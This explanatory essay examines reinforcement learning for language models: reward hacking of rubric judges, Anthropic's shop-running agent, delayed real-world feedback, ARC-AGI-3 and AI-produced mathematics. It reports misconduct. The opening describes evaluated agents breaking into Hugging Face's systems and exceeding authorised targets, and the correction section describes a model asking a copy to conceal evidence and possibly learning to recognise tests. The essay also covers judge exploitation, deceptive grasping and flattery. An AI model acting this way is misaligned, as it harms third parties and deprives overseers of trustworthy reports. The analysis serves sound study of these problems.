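In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

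### What helps, and what it costs

The most direct way to reduce this exploitation is to use a more accurate judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge agreed with the three reference models on 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. With the stronger judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow during training. But accurate judges are expensive, and training requires judging every attempt. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

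Another approach is to use several judges. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), a second model assesses each answer without the rubric, and its assessment determines how much weight the rubric score gets in training. The training score fell from 0.564 to 0.549, while an independent evaluator rated the answers higher. The extra assessments require more computation, and they help only if the judges make different mistakes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made nearly the same kinds of mistakes.

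Developers can also limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, as GRPO's penalty term does. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier and didn't make the model better at any given distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping at the right time requires knowing where true reward peaks, which couldn't be seen from the training score in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge. They found that the model's own probabilities provide a signal that takes less compute than a panel of judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

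More preference data allows more drift, but not much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the permitted divergence, or d² in Gao and colleagues' notation. If M rises from a thousand to a million, log M doubles. The model can then drift twice as far in terms of K, but the best achievable gain rises by only about 41%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a large reward model in place of people, fitted this rule closely. For the analogy with AlphaZero, this is a serious restriction. AlphaZero became superhuman by moving very far from its starting policy, and it could do so because its reward stayed accurate however far it went.

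Developers can instead refresh the reward during training. If they train a new reward model at k equally spaced points, counting the first, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gain of β · d · log k. In the illustration above, the whole gain had disappeared at d = 7.4. With a new reward model halfway to that point, the gain at d = 7.4 would be 0.5 × 7.4 × 0.693 = 2.56. This calculation, which the researchers did not test, assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first on the answers the language model is writing by then. Each refresh also needs new human judgements.

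Rubrics offer ways to change the reward with less computation. Yang and colleagues hide a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward only some of the time. Hiding about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, without extra calls to a judge. But the peak score hardly changed, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a more targeted method that revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Motwani and colleagues' story-writing experiment also suggests that a changing reward stays useful for longer than a fixed one.

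### Can users correct the reward in time?

Silver and Sutton's proposal also relies on updating the reward, since they expect user feedback to help "identify and correct any misalignment". The experiments give this idea some support, since the damage came mostly from continuing to train against a fixed reward.

Correction works well when users notice a fault quickly and can undo its effects. If an assistant learns that sweeter cakes get better ratings and adds too much sugar, somebody will complain after the next cake. Speed also matters in training, because in Wang and colleagues' runs a trick could spread widely in about 100 steps. A developer who compares judges every 20 steps has a good chance of catching it. Users of the finished model would complain too late to prevent it, but their complaints could still improve the next version.

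Users can't object to a fault they don't see. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people watching were satisfied, so their feedback reinforced the deception. A health assistant might improve a patient's sleep and resting heart rate with a drug that slowly damages the liver. Changing the reward once the patient objects won't repair the liver. User satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because an assistant can raise it with flattery or false reassurance.

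Correction could even make faults harder to find, if training removes the behaviour people object to but leaves similar behaviour they miss. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But it warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI had reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. When Astra then scored 0% on OpenAI's test, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident, said he did not find such a sudden fall encouraging, Transformer reports. The score alone doesn't show whether the model stopped cheating or became better at recognising the test, and METR says that ruling out the second possibility requires deep access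 to a developer's internal systems.

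## Tasks in the open world, where feedback is slow and costly

A reward that takes a year to arrive is of little use in training, even if no model can cheat it. In most work outside games, proofs and programs, results come late, cost money and depend on many things besides the model's actions. Running a small shop is one example. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company let its model Claude run an automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month, in partnership with Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company.

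Claude, running a shop under the name Claudius, lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that newer models, better software and stricter procedures later eliminated most of the loss-making weeks. Anthropic didn't train the model to run a shop, so the project is better evidence about what kind of environment a business is than about how well a model would learn from it.

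### A shop compared with a Go board

Go has a few fixed rules, while a shop must follow all the laws that apply to its business. An engineer at Anthropic proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius, the agent running the shop, and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. The environment also changes while the agent learns. Staff gradually tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, so a policy that failed early on might have worked a few months later.

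Both players in Go see the whole board, but when someone reported thefts from the shop's fridge, Claudius had no way to find out who the thieves were. Software can supply some of the missing information. In the second phase, for example, Claudius could always look up what it had paid for an item, but no inventory system records what a customer would have been willing to pay.

AlphaGo Zero could take back a move during its search and try another from the same position, but a shopkeeper can't go back in time and offer the same customers a different price. Bad purchases also stay on the shelf. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a San Francisco boutique where an agent chooses the products and sets the prices.

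AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games per second, and losing one used up only computation. A shop needs a week to measure a week's sales, and its mistakes cost money. In a drug programme, mistakes may harm patients. People therefore restrict what an AI system can try in these settings. Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. This is sensible, but it slows practice and rules out some experiments the model might have learned from.

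Go also has a single aim, while a shop should make a profit, obey the law and please its customers. Few owners decide in advance how much profit they would give up to please a customer. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems arose because its training to be helpful led it to make business decisions as a friend would.

### The arithmetic of experience

If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had taken eight hours, the length of a working day in the shop, playing them one after another would have taken about 4,500 years. With 10,000 copies playing at once, it would have taken about 160 days.

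This assumes that each result is available as soon as the attempt ends. If it isn't, the total time is roughly

T = N · h / m + R · d

where N is the number of attempts, h is the length of each and m is the number of copies working at once. R is the number of rounds of learning, and d is how long each round has to wait for its results. In Go, d was practically zero. Suppose that the shop needs 20 rounds and has to wait a year each time to find out whether its decisions paid off. With 10,000 copies, the total is 0.4 + 20 = 20.4 years. With a million copies, the first term falls to less than two days, but the total is still 20 years.

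Training may need more than twenty rounds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had 10,400 updates, which would take 200 years if each had to wait a week for results. Developers could use fewer, larger rounds, but more of the attempts would come from an outdated version of the model. They could also open a new shop every week and get weekly results after the first year, but each result would still concern decisions made a year earlier.

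A value function can shorten the wait by estimating the year's profit from the first month's sales. But it first needs data from enough complete years to learn which early results predict profit. Heavy discounts, for example, may raise sales in the first month but lower profit for the year.

More computing power can also add more AI shopkeepers, but not the other things a shop needs. Ten thousand shops would need ten thousand fridges and enough customers, and shops in the same city would compete with each other. Silver and Sutton call the wait for real-world results a "natural brake" and count it among the safety benefits of their approach.

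### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of prior knowledge

A pretrained model doesn't have to start with random orders and prices. Claudius could search for suppliers and answer customers from the first day. But it might still need many attempts to become good at the job. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was also pretrained, made about 5.3 million attempts at its practice problems.

A model needs far less practice if it can work out what to do as it goes along, without changing its parameters. The clearest measurements of this ability come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes the option to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two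 completed. It also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a typical successful person:

S = (h / a)²

Here h is the person's number of actions and a is the model's. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

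In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the Standard harness. This harness, the software that connects a model to the task, gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored up to 99.9% with a second harness that also used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves. With this second harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

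This is strong evidence that learning a new task doesn't have to take millions of attempts. The Atari agent that Irpan described needed 83 hours of play to reach human-level performance on the median game, while Astra usually learned an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person. But the 62.7% run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per game for the human testers, before bonuses.

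Not all of the rise from 0.50% reflects better learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol's score to retaining its reasoning and compressing long histories. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that people no longer needed fewer steps than models on text versions of five of the games, which suggests that visual and spatial reasoning caused part of the gap. Practice on similar games could also have helped. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on many tasks resembling its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended this, but its results for Astra don't show whether the same happened with ARC-AGI-3.

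ARC-AGI-3 is also a set of games. Unlike in Go, the player has to discover the rules and the aim, but most of Go's other advantages remain. The games wait for the player, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. A player can restart a level at any time, which uses one action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. Pressing a button once in such a game may be enough to learn what it does. A shopkeeper who changes one price for a day learns almost nothing, because the weather and the day of the week also affect sales.

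### Grounded rewards in practice

Silver and Sutton write that agents connected to the world will have "no shortage of grounded signals" to learn from. This is true, but each of their main examples is much harder to learn from than a win at Go:

| Signal | Typical delay | What else affects it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | Weeks | Illness, heat, medicines | Strength, injuries |
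| Exam results | Months | Difficulty of the exam, other teaching | Skills the exam doesn't test |
| Profit | Weeks to years | Weather, competitors, fashions | Legality, harm to others |

Noise alone can make a useful lesson very expensive. Suppose that one pricing policy earns the shop $10 a week more than another, but that weekly profit typically varies by $100 (the standard deviation σ) for unrelated reasons. If Δ is the true difference, an owner who wants the difference to be twice its standard error has to observe each policy for

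n = 8σ² / Δ² = 8 × 100² / 10² = 800 weeks

To compare the two policies, one shop would need to run each for over 15 years. With 1,600 similar shops, half using each policy, a week would be enough. Running more copies therefore reduces noise but doesn't shorten the delay in feedback, and it requires more shops as well as more copies of the model.

It is also hard to tell which decision produced a result. Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the software and the instructions, and added the chief executive, while customers lost interest in asking for discounts. Profits improved, but Anthropic writes that this may have happened despite the chief executive. In Go, only the two players' moves affect the result. An owner can separate causes by changing one thing at a time in randomly chosen shops, but each comparison needs more shops or more time.

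The chief executive's record also shows how a measure can improve while the problem remains. After Anthropic introduced the chief executive, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up revenue entirely. A model trained to reduce discounts might learn to make the same substitution. Profit would be a better reward because it also counts refunds, but it could still favor illegal deals like the onion contract, which might have been profitable.

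Grounded rewards still have an advantage over someone's opinion of a plan, because they can show that a plan works when many people would doubt it. After the losses in the first phase, a sensible adviser might have told the shop to stop selling tungsten cubes. But an agent that designed merchandise later made a profit on some types of cube, especially once Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine.

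### Bought and simulated practice

Practice in the real world is slow, so AI companies buy artificial environments. For a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use them. A typical environment is a copy of a website or office program, with tasks and a way to grade them. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb. Developers can reset the copy instantly and run thousands at once, and a mistaken booking has no real consequences.

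Interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee gave a figure of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, far fewer than AlphaProof's 80 million formal statements.

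Actual spending is less certain. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments. ForkLog, a news site, reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on environments and human experts in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Even the 2030 figure is less than half the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing in 2026.

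Quality limits the supply of tasks more than money does. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained of buggy website copies and said it takes many rounds of revision to stop models from cheating. They also wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time. Poor tasks also waste computing power. One estimate puts the computation for training on a single task at about $2,400, more than most tasks cost. Models can write some environments, as in SPADE, but the builders still have to make sure the grading is sound.

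Office software suits this approach because a good copy can behave almost exactly like the original. Computer-use agents have improved quickly on OSWorld, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% in February 2026, about what people had scored on the original version of the test. These scores don't show how much purchased environments contributed to the improvement.

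Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, also from Andon Labs, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model must handle daily fees and dishonest suppliers, and its score is the average of five runs. The simulation removes the year-long wait, but it is less faithful than a real shop because its customers buy only what its designers expect customers to buy. Anthropic says it set up the real shop partly because simulations "only get you so far".

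Language models can also play the customers, but they may share the shopkeeper's weaknesses. The chief executive in Project Vend ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the shopkeeper, and had many of the same blind spots. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Sutton makes the more general objection that other people's thoughts matter to an agent and it cannot learn them from any synthetic data.

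### World models and learning on the job

An agent could instead build its own simulator, or world model, from what it observes. An agent running a shop might use one to predict next week's sales at different prices and compare many plans before trying one. But planning tends to favor options that the model wrongly rates highly. If coffee has never cost more than $4 and the model wrongly predicts that customers would buy just as much at $9, the agent will choose $9. One week of poor sales would correct the mistake, so the agent still needs real experience, but less of it than it would without a world model.

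GPT-6 Astra did something similar in ARC-AGI-3. Using a harness that let it run code, it first wrote a program to find its way through a maze game with guards. It then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This counts, as MuZero does, against Sutton's claim that no system learns a model and plans with it, though Astra may have taken its ideas of mazes and patrols from human text instead of discovering them. The game was also deterministic, so a single wrong prediction revealed a mistake in the program, whereas even a good model of coffee sales can be wrong on any given day.

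Models could also keep learning after release. Javed's example is Cursor, a programming tool whose autocomplete model learns from its users. As he understands it, the company collects data from thousands or millions of people, then updates the model once for all of them. This suits autocomplete because programmers accept or reject suggestions within seconds, but Javed objects that it is an inefficient way to teach a model one user's particular needs. A single shop has the same problem, since it produces only one slow stream of results.

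For now, such an agent can keep its lessons in notes and procedures. One of Anthropic's most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. But people did much of the learning in that case, because they noticed the problem and wrote the instruction.

### What more computing can and cannot overcome

When a program can simulate an environment accurately, more computing power largely removes the shortage of experience, because it can run more copies of the simulation, and failures there harm nobody. This is true of much office software but less true of a shop, because only observations of real customers can show whether simulated ones behave realistically, and more computing power doesn't produce more of those observations.

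More computing also lets a model think longer between attempts. Astra's results suggest that this can greatly reduce the practice a model needs, at least when feedback is immediate and reliable. In the formula for total time, better reasoning would reduce R, the number of rounds. If careful analysis of each year's results let the shop learn in five rounds instead of 20, the wait would fall from 20 years to five. The time per round, d, would still be a year, unless early signs proved reliable enough to replace the final result.

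Computation can rule out many bad plans in advance, but it can't make a real action reversible. The first real trial of a new drug still exposes patients to risk. Computation also can't determine what a shop's goals should be. A model could calculate how much profit a more generous refund policy would cost, but the owner would still have to decide whether the goodwill was worth it.

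## Discoveries that go beyond the human record

When a model solves an old exam problem, it may only be recombining what people have already written. A result that nobody had before, checked by someone other than the system's maker, is better evidence that the system has gone beyond human data.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced mathematical discoveries that had already been published. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, said GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

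New results have since come from programs that search for solutions that score well on an exact measure, and from RL-trained language models that work out the results themselves.

### Searching against an exact score

The standard way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applied twice, his method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

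DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) used AlphaZero's combination of search and training to look for better methods of multiplying matrices. It treated the problem as a single-player game that starts from a three-dimensional grid of numbers representing the multiplication. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the grid and corresponds to one multiplication in the finished method, so the player tries to reduce the grid to zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a method for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

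FunSearch (2023) replaced the game-playing network with a language model that writes short programs. One of them built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, where the previous record was 496. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended this approach to longer programs:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores each version.
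2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. Gemini models suggest changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new version, and AlphaEvolve stores the promising ones in the database. It then returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve improves the programs in its database, but its language models' weights need not change. It therefore has a search and an exact score, as AlphaZero did, but lacks the step in which the network learns from the search, so Gemini starts a new problem no better at suggesting changes than it was before.

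AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It works with both ordinary and complex numbers. The saving grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels of the method take about 10% fewer multiplications (48⁵, or about 255 million, instead of 49⁵, or about 282 million). Hassabis calls the discovery AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment". Anyone can check the method by multiplying out its formulas, and Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues soon used it to derive a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

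This kind of search works best when the evaluator can tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. A method with 48 multiplications is clearly better than one with 49, but a partial proof is much harder to score.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

The clearest independent test of language models on unsolved problems is FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, nobody knew a solution to any of them in August 2026, and none of the tested models had a published training cutoff later than June. The models could use an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022 but had no internet access. Epoch AI, which didn't make any of the models, ran the test and checked the proofs in Lean.

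Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, each in about 15 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved no problems. In further attempts, mostly with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

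Astra disproved the first conjecture in all six attempts, once for $47, so its success was not luck. But 172 attempts at other problems all failed. The required Lean proof can also be far longer than the argument it formalizes. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof was 18 pages long in ordinary language, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

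By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for showing whether a smooth fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can form. In the proof, a vortex gets thinner and faster under a smooth external force.

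According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave versions of the problem to groups of agents, all running on an unreleased model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used another AI system to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and found it 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, their work would total about 100 years. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version of the proof.

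The proof by OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The two mathematicians had built singularities by combining infinitely many smooth layers, but this required a force that was not smooth, an obstacle the agents overcame. The result can still be new, since mathematicians also build on each other's work, but AlphaZero had no such help from people.

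OpenAI had also started the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before publication, but says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

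Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it had been solved. But in September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think any person had completely verified the 166-page paper. The Clay Institute's rules require at least two years of scrutiny before it considers a prize, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

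In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, a singularity with no external force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

### What mathematicians have confirmed

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. If each group answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them, but the groups may not correspond to single problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes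 proof took.

Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, but a company representative said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Some of the remaining papers are hard to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes the paper on one of his favourite problems as so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

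One manuscript contains an argument by OpenAI's model that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this, because it states that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood negative ones, have real part 1/2. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis in November therefore confirms the model's claim, but not its argument.

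Of these major results, Alpöge's own proof has the strongest outside confirmation. Lean specialists certified it within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't yet fully understand. Lean could check the proof, but a person or a trained judge model could hardly have rewarded it with confidence.

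It may not have been the only proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it.

### A disputed enzyme

Unpublished human work makes novelty even harder to establish in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced a result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

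Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and selected 20 for closer study. One agent found a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a gene for a known enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART. People carried out the laboratory experiments, which haven't yet established what the system does.

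Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already studied the system for four years without publishing its findings. The team had used Claude regularly for three years and given it important findings about the enzyme, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. Mestre worries that Anthropic may have used this information to train later versions. Anthropic replies that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system, that it didn't train Claude on users' input, and that its biologists have no access to such conversations.

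Outsiders can't settle the dispute without Anthropic's training data and the Copenhagen team's records. Even if Anthropic is right that Claude found the result independently, this would be impressive but not new, because people already knew the result and hadn't published it. Hassabis gives a similar example, in which DeepMind's "co-scientist" arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing.

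### Training, search or computing power

AlphaTensor is the best evidence here that AlphaZero's method of learning can lead to new knowledge, because it used RL and search without a language model. AlphaEvolve shows that search with an exact score can also lead to new knowledge without further training of the language models it uses. Those models still mattered, because random changes to code rarely produce a working program. Their skill came from earlier training, which for recent Gemini models includes pretraining and RL.

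It is much harder to say what RL contributed to the proofs by language models. Epoch AI gave five models the same tools and budget, and only Astra solved anything. The difference must therefore lie largely in the models, but they differ in pretraining as well as RL. A better experiment would give the same model the same open problems before and after RL, with equal computing power. In its account of its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI doesn't include such a comparison or explain how it trained the model.

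Pretraining contributed ideas. In August, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by Astra, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Models can also look up ideas while they work, as the Navier–Stokes agents could.

More computing power also helped. Astra's additional attempts at the Erdős problems raised the number it solved from two to five, but they cost about ten times as much as the official run, and most of the problems remained unsolved. Without knowing how many agents OpenAI needed, nobody can tell whether 100 agents would have found the Navier–Stokes proof in a few more weeks.

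The main obstacle may sometimes be choosing the right problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi relays a claim that two earlier models could also prove one of Astra's ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, once people asked them to. Successes chosen after the fact also reveal little about how often a model fails. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems but didn't disclose how many.

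### New moves and new games

In March 2026, Hassabis reserved the term "true original invention" for creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than finding a new strategy in one. By this standard, even the mathematical results are closer to new moves, because people had posed the problems and decided they mattered.

Some AI discoveries have changed how others approach problems. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to one of Erdős's problems that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had been used to solve other important problems, although the work did not create a new field.

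Training a system to invent a game would require a reward for depth and elegance. A program could measure part of a game's depth by checking whether players keep improving with practice and whether stronger players reliably beat weaker ones. Elegance is harder to score, and a game that keeps computers improving might still bore human players.

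## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to the rest

Most of the discoveries that outsiders have confirmed came from fields where a program can check the result. If practice improves language models only in such fields, it will produce systems like AlphaZero, each superhuman at its own task and no use for the others. A model could then prove theorems that no person can and still give mediocre legal advice. The claim that models will become broadly superhuman therefore depends, in fields with no usable reward, on *transfer*, meaning improvement on tasks they have not practised.

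In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner writes that how far AI progresses will largely depend on two questions, one of which is how much training on automatically graded tasks improves performance on other tasks. SPIRAL's models got better at mathematics by playing small games, which is encouraging, but both the games and the mathematics have exact answers.

### What practice in mathematics does to other skills

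Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned to imitate correct solutions to the same problems by a larger model, including its long reasoning. These are some of the scores, in percent:

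| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The model trained with RL improved on every test, while the one trained by imitation got worse at programming, medicine, following instructions and conversation. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and again found that those trained with RL more often kept or improved their other skills.

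They summarise transfer in an index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For the RL model, the index was about 80 on other reasoning tests and 29 on tests that need little reasoning. Each figure depends heavily on one test where the original model did very badly. The first would fall to about 15 without the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%. The second would fall to about 5 without the conversation test. A raw pretrained model often scores badly because it doesn't answer in the form a test expects, and many kinds of training can fix that. On the remaining tests, RL on mathematics helped programming and science considerably but barely affected medicine or following instructions. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that RL on mathematics preserved a more balanced mix of skills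 than imitation did, with limited gains outside mathematics.

### Is RL the reason?

Comparisons between RL and imitation can favour RL, because RL gives a model several attempts at each problem, while imitation often uses one solution. To test how much this matters, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured its average score on twelve other reasoning tests. RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitating one correct solution per problem gave a lower average than RL.

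The researchers then trained the imitating model on about 138,000 attempts, as many as RL had used. Around 98,000 of these had wrong final answers, though they may have contained some correct steps. Imitation now did as well as RL on the other tests, and even better when 90% of the attempts came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one. This seems to be partly because the larger datasets contained more of the rare solution methods, which helped with unfamiliar questions. But getting most of that data required training a model with RL first.

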